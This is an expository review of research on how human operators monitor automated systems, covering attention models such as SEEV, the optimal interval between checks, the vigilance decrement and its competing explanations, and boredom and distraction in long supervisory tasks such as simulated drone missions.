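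People look less often at places that take more effort to reach by moving their eyes or head. Among the seven dial arrangements in the 2018 experiment, the one with the fastest dials in the middle led people to make 1.00 extra looks per second for each extra cycle per second of bandwidth, compared with 0.44 in the arrangement that required the most eye movement. Detection was 52.9 percent in the easiest arrangement and 48.1 percent in the hardest. A display takes the same effort to reach whether it is quiet or busy, but there is less reason to look when it is quiet, so operators may stop checking an inconvenient display altogether.

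Expectancy is how often the operator expects something to happen in a given place. It corresponds to Senders's bandwidth, except that the operator has to learn it. Each time the operator looks and nothing has happened, they have a reason to lower their expectancy, as the student with the dead dial seems to have done.

Value is the importance of the information, or the consequences of missing it. A quiet spell should not reduce it, because a reactor fault is just as serious after a calm month as after a busy one. But researchers have found it hard to separate value from expectancy. In 1950, Fitts, Jones and Milton reported on where 40 pilots looked during landings, and took frequent looks as a sign that an instrument was important. Moray later suggested that pilots might have looked at those instruments more often simply because the needles moved faster. Nobody could check, because Fitts and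 his colleagues had not recorded the needles' movements. Fleetwood varied value directly by offering different numbers of points for catching events on different dials. This affected how long people looked at each dial, but he tested only five people in each of his three experiments.

For example, suppose all the weights are 1 and a busy control panel rates 2 for salience, 1 for effort, 4 for expectancy and 5 for value. Its score is 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. If a message screen also scores 10, the operator should divide their looking time equally between the two. If the panel then goes quiet, its salience falls to 0 and its expectancy to 1. Its score drops to 0 − 1 + 1 + 5 = 5, and its share of looking falls from a half to a third, although it is as important as before.

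SEEV may understate the problem by adding expectancy to value. An ordinary expected-value calculation multiplies the chance of an event by its importance. If SEEV did the same, the panel's score in this example would fall from 21 to 4, and importance would add nothing to the score of a panel on which the operator expected no events.

### How well SEEV predicts looking and noticing

Horrey, Wickens and Consalus applied SEEV to people in a driving simulator who also had to use a device in the car. The model accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in where they looked. That percentage is less impressive because the model only divided their looks between the device and the road, so if it got one share right, it would get the other nearly right as well.

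Eisma and his colleagues add that the terms overlap. A fast needle is salient, the operator expects events on it, and the operator may also assume that it matters more. A good fit therefore does not show which term explains where the operator looks. This matters for a quiet display because an alarm would make up for low salience, whereas low expectancy might call for a fixed schedule of checks.

SEEV predicts where people look, but an operator can look at a fault without noticing it, or notice one without looking directly at it. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) attribute many aircraft accidents partly to pilots' failure to notice inconspicuous, unexpected events away from the centre of their vision. An extended model, N-SEEV, is meant to predict such failures. According to *N-SEEV* (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009), the model predicts how people divide their gaze among displays,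 how likely they are to look from one display to another, and how many eye movements they make before looking at a new signal.

The original SEEV model estimates where a pilot is likely to be looking when an event occurs. N-SEEV then estimates the pilot's chance of noticing the event, based on its distance from that point, its salience, and how much the pilot expected it. If a pilot rarely looks at a quiet display, an event on it will usually begin in peripheral vision. The pilot probably won't be expecting it either, so low expectancy reduces the chance of noticing both directly and by making the pilot look there less often.

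Steelman-Allen and her colleagues report that N-SEEV closely matched pilots' scanning and noticing times in preliminary tests. In a companion paper, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) compared the model's predictions with how often pilots had missed events in earlier experiments. The correlation was 0.72, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation. That is accurate enough to help rank cockpit designs, but probably not to predict how often a given crew will miss a given warning. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, likewise recommend using such models to narrow down the possible layouts.

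### How often an operator should check

SEEV describes what people tend to do, which may differ from what they should do. Senders and his colleagues sketched how an operator should decide when to look if the operator only wants to know whether a reading is within limits. Each look is a burden, and a reading outside the limits does some harm, so the operator should look once the probability of such a reading is high enough to justify the look. Carbonell extended this idea to several instruments in 1966. In his model, the operator looks next at the instrument with the highest risk, which depends on the probability that it has passed its limit and on the harm if it has. Each instrument's risk grows until the operator looks at it.

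A simpler rule illustrates how reliability affects checking. Suppose that a machine fails at random at a rate of r times per hour, and that each failure costs L for every hour it goes undetected. The operator checks every T hours, at a cost of k per look. The looks then cost k/T per hour. A failure can occur at any point between two looks, so on average it goes undetected for T/2 hours and costs LT/2. With r failures per hour, the total hourly cost is:

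C = k/T + rLT/2

More frequent looks raise the first term and lower the second. The cost is lowest where its rate of change with T is zero, which means that −k/T² + rL/2 = 0. Solving for T gives the best interval:

T = √(2k/(rL))

The table applies the rule to two machines, with k = 1 and L = 100. The second fails a hundred times less often.

| | Less reliable machine | More reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
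| Failures per hour (r) | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Average time between failures | 50 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Best interval between looks (T) | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Total hourly cost | 2 | 0.2 |
| Average time a failure goes undetected | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Average loss per failure | 50 | 500 |

The operator of the more reliable machine should check it a tenth as often, and the total cost also falls to a tenth, but each failure does ten times as much damage. An investigator who finds that a fault went undetected for five hours may be inclined to blame the operator, even if the operator followed the best possible schedule. Researchers disagree about when sparse checking counts as complacency.

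The rule assumes that every look finds the fault. If each look had only an even chance of finding it, the operator would need one extra check on average, and the average delay would rise from 0.5T to 1.5T. The best interval for the less reliable machine would then fall from an hour to about 35 minutes. The rule also assumes that losses build up steadily. If a fault becomes irreversible after 20 minutes, neither schedule in the table is any use, and the machine needs an alarm or somebody watching it constantly.

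The operator also has to know the failure rate. Someone who mistakes the less reliable machine for the more reliable one will check it every ten hours, which raises the hourly cost from 2 to 10.1. The opposite mistake leads to hourly checks on the more reliable machine, which raises its hourly cost from 0.2 to 1.01. Both mistakes multiply the cost by about five, but the first adds ten times as much as the second.

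Real operators have little chance to learn such rates. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would see the more reliable machine fail about once every two and a half years, and would find nothing wrong each time they checked in between. If they concluded that the machine never fails, their estimate of r would be zero, and if they followed the rule, they would never check again.

People also don't check at fixed intervals. The dial experiments suggest that they look sooner at a reading that is close to its limit. This works better than a fixed schedule when a fault develops gradually, but it doesn't help when a machine fails without warning. Senders's students checked slow dials too often, but even the slowest needle completed its fastest swings in about half a minute, so the result is little evidence of how often people would check a machine that runs for months without a fault.

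The burden of each look, k, is perhaps the hardest term to estimate. An operator with nothing else to do gives up very little by glancing at a screen. If k fell from 1 to 0.01, the best interval between looks at the more reliable machine would fall from ten hours to one, so by this rule idle operators should check more often than busy ones. But people find long watches tiring, and the burden of a look may be much greater than the second it takes.

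## Why detection falls as a watch goes on

People who watch several dials can miss a signal because they are looking at the wrong one. Norman Mackworth gave his observers only one thing to look at, and they still missed more signals as time went on.

Mackworth's work began when the Royal Air Force asked him to study a wartime problem. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on monitoring.

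### Mackworth's clock

Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, advancing by the same distance every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report each skip. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every 100 steps.

Observers watched for either one or two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. In later experiments with many different tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

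Mackworth also varied the conditions. Observers who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. Another group had to listen for a telephone message during a two-hour watch. Waiting for it made their detection worse overall, but detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour, encouraging them to try harder. Mackworth told a third group to expect more signals once a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone. The aircraft entered the zone after an hour, but the warning made no difference to their detection.

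The telephone call is a reason to doubt Shalev's conclusion that people cannot keep up their performance for long periods. A short message cannot have rested the observers, so they must still have been able to detect signals they had been missing. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports Mackworth's finding elsewhere that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so perhaps the interruption did more than the encouragement.

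### What makes the decline steeper

Observers catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and they respond more slowly when signals come at irregular intervals. Signals typically make up 2 to 5 percent of events in laboratory experiments. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* that the proportion may be even lower at work.

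The rarity of signals probably affects what observers expect. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. Signals appeared on between 2 and 36 percent of trials. When signals were common, people caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall as the session went on, while sensitivity (d') stayed the same.

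When the harmless events between signals come quickly, observers miss more signals and detection declines more steeply, even if experimenters keep the proportion of signals constant. Irregular timing also harms detection, perhaps because observers can no longer rest between events.

Memory may add to the difficulty when the observer must compare each event with a remembered standard, which is called a successive task. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs to compare is present at once. In a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman, some people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise (a simultaneous task) and others for a slightly louder tone in a series of tones (a successive task). The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hit rates fell over the watch in all four conditions, but d' fell only in the successive task at the faster rate.

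Later evidence was less clear-cut. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. The average effect size, which measures the fall relative to the scatter in the scores, was 0.71. When events came quickly and the signals were physical changes, such as changes in loudness, the effect was 0.72 for successive tasks and 0.74 for simultaneous ones.

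Having to remember a target may only make people slower. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) had 57 students watch pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes, with a new pair every two seconds. One group compared the two letters with each other, and the other compared them with a combination they had memorised. The memory group declined more steeply only when the researchers imposed a deadline and so counted some slow answers as misses. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest difference. Real operators may also face deadlines, in which case a slow answer can be as bad as no answer.

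Complicated displays do not always make detection decline more. Jerison found that when people monitored three displays, their detection declined from the first signal onward. But Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources, sometimes for hours, and found little or no decline. Those people still missed many signals, so a lack of decline does not mean that an operator is detecting signals well.

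### The competing explanations

Psychologists have offered many explanations for the vigilance decrement. The table lists five that make different predictions.

| Explanation | Why detection falls | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Watching uses up attentional resources faster than they recover | Demanding tasks cause a steeper decline, and people find watching hard work |
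| Mindlessness | Repetition turns the task into a routine, so people stop paying attention | More monotonous tasks cause a steeper decline, and people put in little effort |
| Resource control | Capacity stays the same, but people lose control over where it goes | Mind wandering increases as detection falls |
| Opportunity cost | Other uses of attention come to seem more worthwhile | Interest and incentives slow the decline |
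| Expectancy | People learn how rare signals are and demand more evidence | Hits and false alarms fall together, with no loss of sensitivity |

Resource depletion, which Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended in 2008, has long been the dominant theory, but it doesn't easily explain the shape of the decline. If resources drain faster than they recover, detection should keep falling, but it mostly levels off after about half an hour. Perhaps observers settle into using resources only as fast as they recover them. Without an independent measure of resources, though, this is the kind of ad hoc defense that Navon criticized.

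In the 1990s, Robertson, Manly and their colleagues proposed the mindlessness theory, which holds that detection falls because a long watch is too undemanding. In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to reconcile this with the older depletion theory. In their resource control theory, attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, describe resource control as a theory of constant capacity, but Gartenberg and his colleagues describe it as one in which executive control, the ability to keep one's mind on a goal, runs down with use. If Gartenberg and his colleagues are right, resource control is also a depletion theory, and it differs from the older one mainly in what is depleted.

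Kurzban and his colleagues suggested in 2013 that detection falls because someone watching a screen gives up the chance to think about other things, and those things draw more of their attention as time passes. In this account, no mental resource has to run out, which would explain why a telephone call could restore detection so quickly.

The expectancy explanation attributes the fall in detection to a change in the response criterion. Craig suggested that observers at first expect too many signals and so report more than there are. As they learn the true rate, they reduce their reports to match it. He found strong support for this in the results of 30 published studies. By the same process, an operator who has never seen a real fault would come to dismiss almost anything unusual.

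### Workload, blood flow and mind wandering

Robertson and his colleagues designed a task to encourage mindlessness. People press a key for every ordinary event and hold back when the rare signal appears. People who describe themselves as absent-minded did worse on it. But Grubb and colleagues found that absent-minded people did as well as others on a traditional watch, where people press the key only for the rare signal, although they rated it more demanding.

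Grier and colleagues compared the two kinds of task. For 50 minutes, 64 students acted as inspectors in an electronics factory. Twenty times a minute they saw a large green dot between two smaller ones, and the part counted as damaged if one of the small dots was too far out. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts, and the other half for good parts. Detection declined in both groups, but less in the group whose task was meant to be more mindless.

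Both groups rated their workload almost identically, near the top of the scale and far above the ratings of people who had sorted playing cards. They also reported more worry and distress than the card sorters. Grier and colleagues concluded that watching takes effort and that the decrement reflects limits on that effort.

The ratings are good evidence that a long watch is demanding, but weaker evidence that resources run out. The resource-control and opportunity-cost explanations imply that it might be just as tiring to keep bringing one's thoughts back from something more interesting. Both groups also felt less engaged than the card sorters, which fits the mindlessness theory fairly well. Only 16 people in each group rated their workload, and they did so only once, after the watch.

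Supporters of depletion also cite ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain. Blood flow slows as detection falls, especially on the right side, but does not slow in people who look at the same display with nothing to detect. The slowing therefore seems to come from the work of watching for signals and not just from sitting still. But it cannot show whether people had less attention available or were making less effort.

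In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, Martin (2022) found that the pupil's response to the task tracked the decline in performance, but its baseline size did not. Researchers often treat baseline size as a rough sign of arousal, so this is some evidence against the view that observers are simply getting drowsy. As with the blood-flow results, a smaller response could mean either that resources are exhausted or that attention is directed elsewhere.

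Researchers can check whether attention wanders by asking people during the task. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) gave 310 students a ten-minute online version of Robertson's task. The students saw 310 digits and were told to press the space bar for every digit except 3, which appeared 15 times. At 15 other points, the program asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how far their attention had been off the task.

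Over the ten minutes, accuracy fell by about 7 percent and the mind-wandering rating rose by about 26 percent. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48. Resource control theory predicts this, but the correlation doesn't show which came first. Students who are already doing badly may give up and let their minds wander. The ratings stayed low, rising only from about 1.4 to 1.8, so most students reported being mostly on task even at the end.

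Students who said afterwards that they had been motivated or interested showed a smaller increase in mind wandering, and their response times stayed steadier, but their accuracy declined no less than other students'. Schwartzman and colleagues did not try to change anyone's motivation, and students who had noticed their minds wandering may have inferred that they hadn't cared much. The result fits the opportunity-cost explanation but is not a proper test of it.

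### Worse detection or fewer reports

Depletion theorists have mostly assumed that observers lose sensitivity. Researchers have disagreed about this since they began applying signal detection theory to watches. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity, measured as d', fell. By 1977, Swets had reviewed about 30 further applications of the theory, about half of them industrial. He concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline in detection, and often all of it. Where d' fell significantly, it fell by about 20 percent.

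See's analysis of 138 conditions later seemed to show that real losses of sensitivity were common. Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that many of these losses might be illusory. In most watches people raise hardly any false alarms. When they become stricter about what they report as a signal, their hits fall, but their false alarms have almost no room to fall. The calculated d' therefore drops as if they had lost sensitivity.

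Suppose an observer sees 200 non-signals in each half of a watch and raises no false alarms. With the usual correction for zeros, the false-alarm rate in each half is 0.5/201, or about 0.0025, and its z-score is −2.81. If hits fall from 84 percent to 69 percent, the estimated d' falls from 0.99 + 2.81 = 3.80 to 0.50 + 2.81 = 3.31. But a stricter criterion alone could produce the same results. If the true d' stayed at 3.5, the true false-alarm rate would only have to drop from about 0.6 percent to 0.1 percent, which is too small a change to detect with 200 non-signals in each half.

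Thomson and his co-authors tested their argument by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they included an equal number of lures, words for other animals, which provoked more false alarms than words for household objects did. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures, they still found that the criterion became stricter, but they found no loss of sensitivity.

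Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, defended the older view. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and his co-authors ignored large parts of the literature. They accept that measured losses can be artefacts but think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss for every kind of watch. That seems fair, because one experiment with words cannot explain away results from tasks that did produce many false alarms.

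Attentional lapses also complicate estimates of sensitivity and criterion. During a lapse, the observer's response does not depend on the display, so it is effectively a guess. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are only two measurements, so they cannot determine all four unknowns: sensitivity, criterion, how often people lapse and how they guess when they do.

### What psychometric curves add

The remedy is to vary the strength of the signal. A psychometric curve plots how often people report a signal against how strong it is, and usually has an S shape. If people lapse on a proportion λ of trials and guess "signal" on a proportion g of those, the curve is:

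P(x) = λg + (1 − λ) Φ((x − k)/σ)

P(x) is the chance that someone reports a signal of strength x, k is the strength at which an attentive person is equally likely to say yes or no, and σ is the noise in the person's judgement. Φ is the inverse of the z function and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. A stricter criterion raises k and moves the curve of P(x) to the right. Lower sensitivity raises σ and makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, and guesses of "signal" during lapses raise the bottom.

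The table gives figures for an invented observer who has to report any gap of more than 5 millimetres between two dots. Each is the percentage of trials on which the observer reports a signal.

| | 1 mm | 4 mm | 5 mm | 6 mm | 9 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0 | 16 | 50 | 84 | 100 |
| Stricter criterion (k rises from 5 to 6) | 0 | 2 | 16 | 50 | 100 |
| Lower sensitivity (σ rises from 1 to 2) | 2 | 31 | 50 | 69 | 98 |
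| Lapses on 20% of trials, half of the guesses "signal" | 10 | 23 | 50 | 77 | 90 |
| Lapses on 20% of trials, no guesses "signal" | 0 | 13 | 40 | 67 | 80 |

At 6 millimetres, every change makes the observer miss more signals, so an experiment that used only gaps of that size could not easily tell the changes apart. At 9 millimetres, an observer who has become stricter still catches everything, but one whose attention lapses misses up to a fifth of signals that nobody could overlook while paying attention. Such lapses may be the more worrying failure for someone monitoring a reactor.

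*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) applied this method to 99 young adults and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last block of a visual task than in the first. The evidence for lower sensitivity soon weakened. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021), found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity. A preregistered study, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), likewise attributed most of the decrement to changes in criterion and lapses. Other researchers fitted curves to a large existing dataset and found that lapses better explained an apparent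 loss of sensitivity.

McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, then ran a much larger test, in which 356 people had to report when two small marks were unusually far apart. The researchers added moving visual noise and presented 40 trials a minute, because earlier work suggested that sensitivity was most likely to fall under these conditions. They found decisive evidence that people became stricter, lapsed more often and guessed "signal" less often during lapses. They also found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. After reanalysing data from an earlier study, they concluded that its apparent loss of sensitivity had come from fitting the wrong model.

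This is the best evidence so far on what changes during a watch, and it is a serious problem for the usual version of depletion theory. Depletion theorists could reply that depletion makes people lapse more often, but then the finding would no longer distinguish their theory from mindlessness or resource control. Resource control theory has a similar difficulty if attention drifts away gradually, because half-attentive people should also become less sensitive. The theory fits the data better if attention comes and goes more or less completely.

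Other recent results still show d' falling. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reported a substantial fall over 18 minutes among people who received no feedback. But d' was calculated from hits and false alarms, so an increase in lapses could have produced some or all of the fall.

The pattern may also depend on the task. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to judge whether four three-digit numbers came from a higher or a lower range, which tests mental estimation more than eyesight. People again lapsed more often and guessed "signal" less often by the end, but their estimates became more precise. These changes partly cancelled out, so performance hardly declined.

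In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) argue that no single theory accounts for the decrement. They expect progress to come from models that combine attentional control, motivation, mind wandering and other influences. Broadbent had reached much the same view by 1971, and the curves support it to the extent that criterion and lapses change together. But a model that includes every influence can fit any result. Expectancy explains why people become stricter about reporting a signal but not why they miss an obvious one, so at least one other process must cause the lapses. The curves do not show whether that process is boredom, fatigue or a preference for thinking about something else.

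### Whether laboratory watches exaggerate the problem

Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that psychologists largely create the vigilance decrement themselves, and compared it to an illness caused by medical treatment. People in vigilance experiments watch dull displays that someone else has designed and imposed on them, and Hancock attributed the failure more to this arrangement than to the human mind.

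The experiments partly support his objection. Grier and colleagues took away the students' watches and telephones and did not tell them how long the session would last. Most participants were students earning course credit, and they had no stake in finding damaged parts for an imaginary factory. Air traffic controllers, who have real responsibilities and more varied work, seem to maintain their performance better.

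But the research began because trained men at war were missing submarines, and they had a stronger motive to stay alert than any experimenter could supply. Quality-control inspectors also miss more defects as a real shift goes on. The conditions Hancock objects to exist in many real jobs, such as that of a night operator in an automated plant, who did not choose the display and cannot leave it.

The difference in tasks is more awkward. Researchers need many signals and false alarms to measure sensitivity well, so they present events every second or two, in sessions that may last only minutes. Jerison, an early vigilance researcher, complained that deliberately provoking false alarms might remove the defining feature of a watch. Shalev considers it an open question whether a decline over minutes is the same phenomenon as one over an hour.

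This mismatch may not matter much for sensitivity. Earlier researchers found that sensitivity fell mostly when events came quickly, and that people adopted a stricter criterion when events came slowly. If sensitivity holds up at 40 events a minute, there is little reason to expect it to fall in a control room where almost nothing happens. Laboratory findings about lapses are harder to extrapolate. A lapse of a few seconds is enough to miss a brief flash in the laboratory, but when a fault stays on the screen for ten minutes, an operator will miss it only if their lapses are long or frequent, or if they stop looking at the screen altogether.

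## Why operators look for stimulation when the automation is quiet

People in vigilance experiments usually have nothing to do except watch, but operators at work often have a phone, a colleague and controls within reach, and their shifts last much longer. Hart (2010) reports in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* that American drone pilots work shifts of about eight hours in the Army and 12 in the Air Force. She cites a study in which 92 percent of Predator drone pilots reported moderate to total boredom. One Predator pilot described most of the job as "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out". Gao notes in *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading* that such operators have to be present even when they have little to do, either because regulations require it or because the automation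 has limits.

Researchers do not quite agree on what boredom is. In *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots*, Bhana quotes two definitions. Mikulas and Vodanovich describe boredom as low arousal and dissatisfaction caused by a situation with too little stimulation. Fisher describes it as a passing, unpleasant lack of interest in the current activity, with difficulty concentrating on it. Fisher's definition doesn't mention arousal, so a restless, irritated operator can count as bored. Under the first definition, bored people have low arousal, so a researcher who finds that operators are bored may seem to have shown low arousal without measuring it.

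Boredom also differs from underload, because people can feel bored by their work however much attention it takes. For example, the factory inspectors in Grier and colleagues' study rated their job as far more demanding than the card sorters rated theirs, but felt less engaged.

When the system is quiet, an operator can make extra work within the task, as night-shift operators did in an automated plant Bainbridge described when they switched the process to manual. The operator can also turn to another activity, such as reading or talking, or keep facing the screen while thinking about something else, which psychologists call mind wandering. Extra work keeps the operator involved with the system but may disturb automation that was running well. Another activity takes the operator's eyes off the system, but a supervisor can see it, unlike mind wandering.

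### Hart's four-hour missions

Hart ran her experiment at MIT under Mary Cummings, whose laboratory studied how people work with automated systems. Each operator supervised one simulated boat and three simulated aircraft for four hours. The vehicles searched a map for hidden targets, tracked the ones they found and destroyed the hostile ones. An automated planner assigned their tasks. The operators identified targets, answered questions from a command center, and approved missile launches and new schedules. They could also add places to search or ask for a new schedule whenever they liked.

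Hart made the mission slow on purpose. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and there were only four targets, with a new one becoming detectable each hour. She tested people three at a time in a mock control room with snacks, magazines and a spare screen with internet access. They could also use their phones and talk to each other. Software failures spoiled the data from nine of the 39 participants, which left 30.

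Hart varied the workload by having the planner prompt operators to consider a new schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. She measured workload as utilization, the percentage of time an operator was busy with the system, not counting time spent only watching.

| Time between prompts | Utilization Hart aimed for | Utilization the mission required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% | 2.41% |
| 20 minutes | 10% | 1.69% |
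| 30 minutes | 5% | 1.58% |

On average, the mission required operators to work 1.87 percent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They worked an average of 11.4 percent of the time, or about 27 minutes. A typical operator added about 180 searches that nobody had asked for and opened the scheduling tool about 190 times without a prompt, or one of each roughly every 80 seconds. The total time spent working was about the same in all three groups.

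Hart inferred that people are uncomfortable with a low workload and add work until they reach a common level. But the experiment could hardly have shown this. The required work differed between the groups by less than one percentage point, while total utilization had a standard deviation of 3.36 points. With an average of ten people in each group, that difference would be too small to detect amid the variation between individuals. Hart would have got much the same result if people had ignored the requirements and added as much work as they felt like.

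She also used video to classify what each operator was doing throughout the session. Operators directed their attention at the task alone for 34 percent of the time. They divided it for another 22 percent, watching the screen while they ate, stretched or talked, and attended to something else entirely for the remaining 44 percent. Phones, homework, email, books and the like took up 29 percent of the session. The share of time spent on other things ranged from 7 to 79 percent across operators. Directed attention fell by about 13 percentage points from the first hour to the second and by about another 7 in the third, then leveled off.

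The extra work affected the mission. Operators with higher utilization did better at finding targets and destroying hostile ones, but their vehicles tracked targets for less of the available time, with a drop of 0.64 percentage points for each additional percentage point of utilization. Hart attributes this to operators interrupting the planner, which tracked best when they left it alone. The loss was small, since the vehicles still tracked known targets 97 percent of the time on average. It is also uncertain, because the tracking scores failed Hart's checks on two assumptions of her statistical method.

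Busier operators, as measured by utilization, tended to give less accurate answers when the command center asked them about the mission (a correlation of −0.50).

Hart compared her results with an earlier experiment in which people used the same system at utilizations of 30 to 70 percent. Hart's operators, who had little to do, got both the best scores and the worst. More than a third of them destroyed every hostile target, which nobody in the busier experiment did, but five destroyed none. The comparison is rough because the busier missions lasted ten minutes and had five hostile targets, whereas Hart's operators had four hours to destroy two, so a perfect score was probably easier for them to get.

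She concluded that the inverted-U curve, on which performance falls when people have too little to do, does not hold for this kind of work. Earlier in the thesis she had written that her data neither confirmed nor disconfirmed it, which seems closer to the truth. All her operators had utilizations between 5 and 18 percent, so her data covered only the low end of the curve. Many of them still did very well, so low workload does not always harm performance.

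### Whether they were bored or trying to win

Someone who keeps clicking may need stimulation or may just want to do the job well. Hart had offered a $250 gift card for the best performance. She had not told the operators that some targets would stay hidden until later, so anyone who had searched the whole map and found one target had good reason to search it again. The display also plotted the operator's score against the score the planner predicted, which gave operators a reason to open the schedule when their score was lower. The planner was imperfect, and some operators found it frustrating. The 180 extra searches may therefore have had more to do with the mission than with a human need for stimulation.

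A need for stimulation also doesn't easily explain why people stopped where they did. Hart wrote that people "crave at least a moderate level of workload", but the operators could have clicked more, and 11.4 percent is far below the range she called moderate. Perhaps they got the rest of their stimulation from their phones. Operators who spent more time on other things added fewer searches, with a correlation of −0.68, as they would if either clicking or browsing could relieve their boredom. But operators who didn't care about winning would also click less and browse more.

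*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, a follow-up by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues from the same laboratory, adds to the doubt. Nine students each did two four-hour missions that required a utilization of 2.1 percent, but they averaged 14.6 percent. Most of them scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored, and they spent only 12 percent of the time on other things. If people click mainly to relieve boredom, students who were seldom bored should have clicked less than Hart's operators, not more. The clicking might have kept them from getting bored, but they too were competing for a $250 gift card, which might also explain why they clicked so much.

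An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by removing the prize and telling operators exactly when a target might appear. If operators kept clicking during the hours when it could achieve nothing, that would be much better evidence that they need stimulation.

### Whether distraction helped

MIT News reported that the operators were less bored and performed better "with a little distraction". In the published account of the experiment, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) suggest more cautiously that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. They base this largely on the second-best performer, who scored only 1 percent worse than the top performer despite spending much of the session on other things.

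Hart's figures for attention show how little support there is for the stronger claim.

| | Directed at the task | Divided | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 operators | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| The eight best performers | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| The winner | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| The second-best performer | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| The group worst at destroying hostile targets | 24% | 20% | 56% |

The eight best performers were distracted a great deal, but slightly less than the other operators. Two of them attended to other things for about 70 percent of the session and still did well, so heavy distraction evidently did not rule out good performance. This does not show that distraction helped. Across all the operators, those who paid more attention to the task tended to perform better, though the correlation was modest (0.37) and only marginally significant.

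The second-best performer spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant. He turned back to his own mission about 42 times an hour, or once every 86 seconds. The woman he was arguing with also looked away whenever he did, but usually at a project on her laptop, and she did not finish among the best eight. His frequent checks are a plausible way to cope with a quiet system, but he is one person, and the researchers singled him out after seeing his score. They also disagree on how much of the time he was distracted. Mastracchio and colleagues say almost one-third and Hart says 37 percent, while Mkrtchyan and colleagues say 45 percent, apparently because they swapped two of Hart's figures.

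His strategy also suited the mission. The vehicles needed most of an hour to cross the map, so he missed very little by checking only every 86 seconds or so. Someone with 20 seconds to respond to a fault couldn't work that way.

Operators outside the laboratory don't always look back so often. In 2009 the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew 150 miles past their destination, Minneapolis–St. Paul, or about 18 minutes at a cruising speed of roughly 500 miles an hour. Hart attributes the overflight to a loss of vigilance and situational awareness, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues think automation contributed. Automation at least made it possible, since the aircraft flew on steadily without the crew's attention.

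### Thoughts that leave the task

Hart counted operators as attending to the task if they appeared focused on the screen, so she would have included anyone who faced it while thinking about something else. The 34 percent is therefore probably an upper limit on the share of time that operators gave the mission their full attention.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which people's minds wandered from what they were doing between 24 and 60 percent of the time. Long, easy and monotonous tasks encourage mind wandering, as does familiar material. If Hart's operators were thinking of something else for just a quarter of the time they seemed to be concentrating, they gave the mission their full attention for about 26 percent of the session.

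Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment in which Casner and Schooler studied mind wandering among pilots. The pilots flew the approach to an airport in a simulator, following beacons at altitudes that an air traffic controller gave them, and had to report their positions to the controller. At set moments, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. Pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. They could have used the free time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters. Mind wandering also led pilots to forget some of the reports they had to make.

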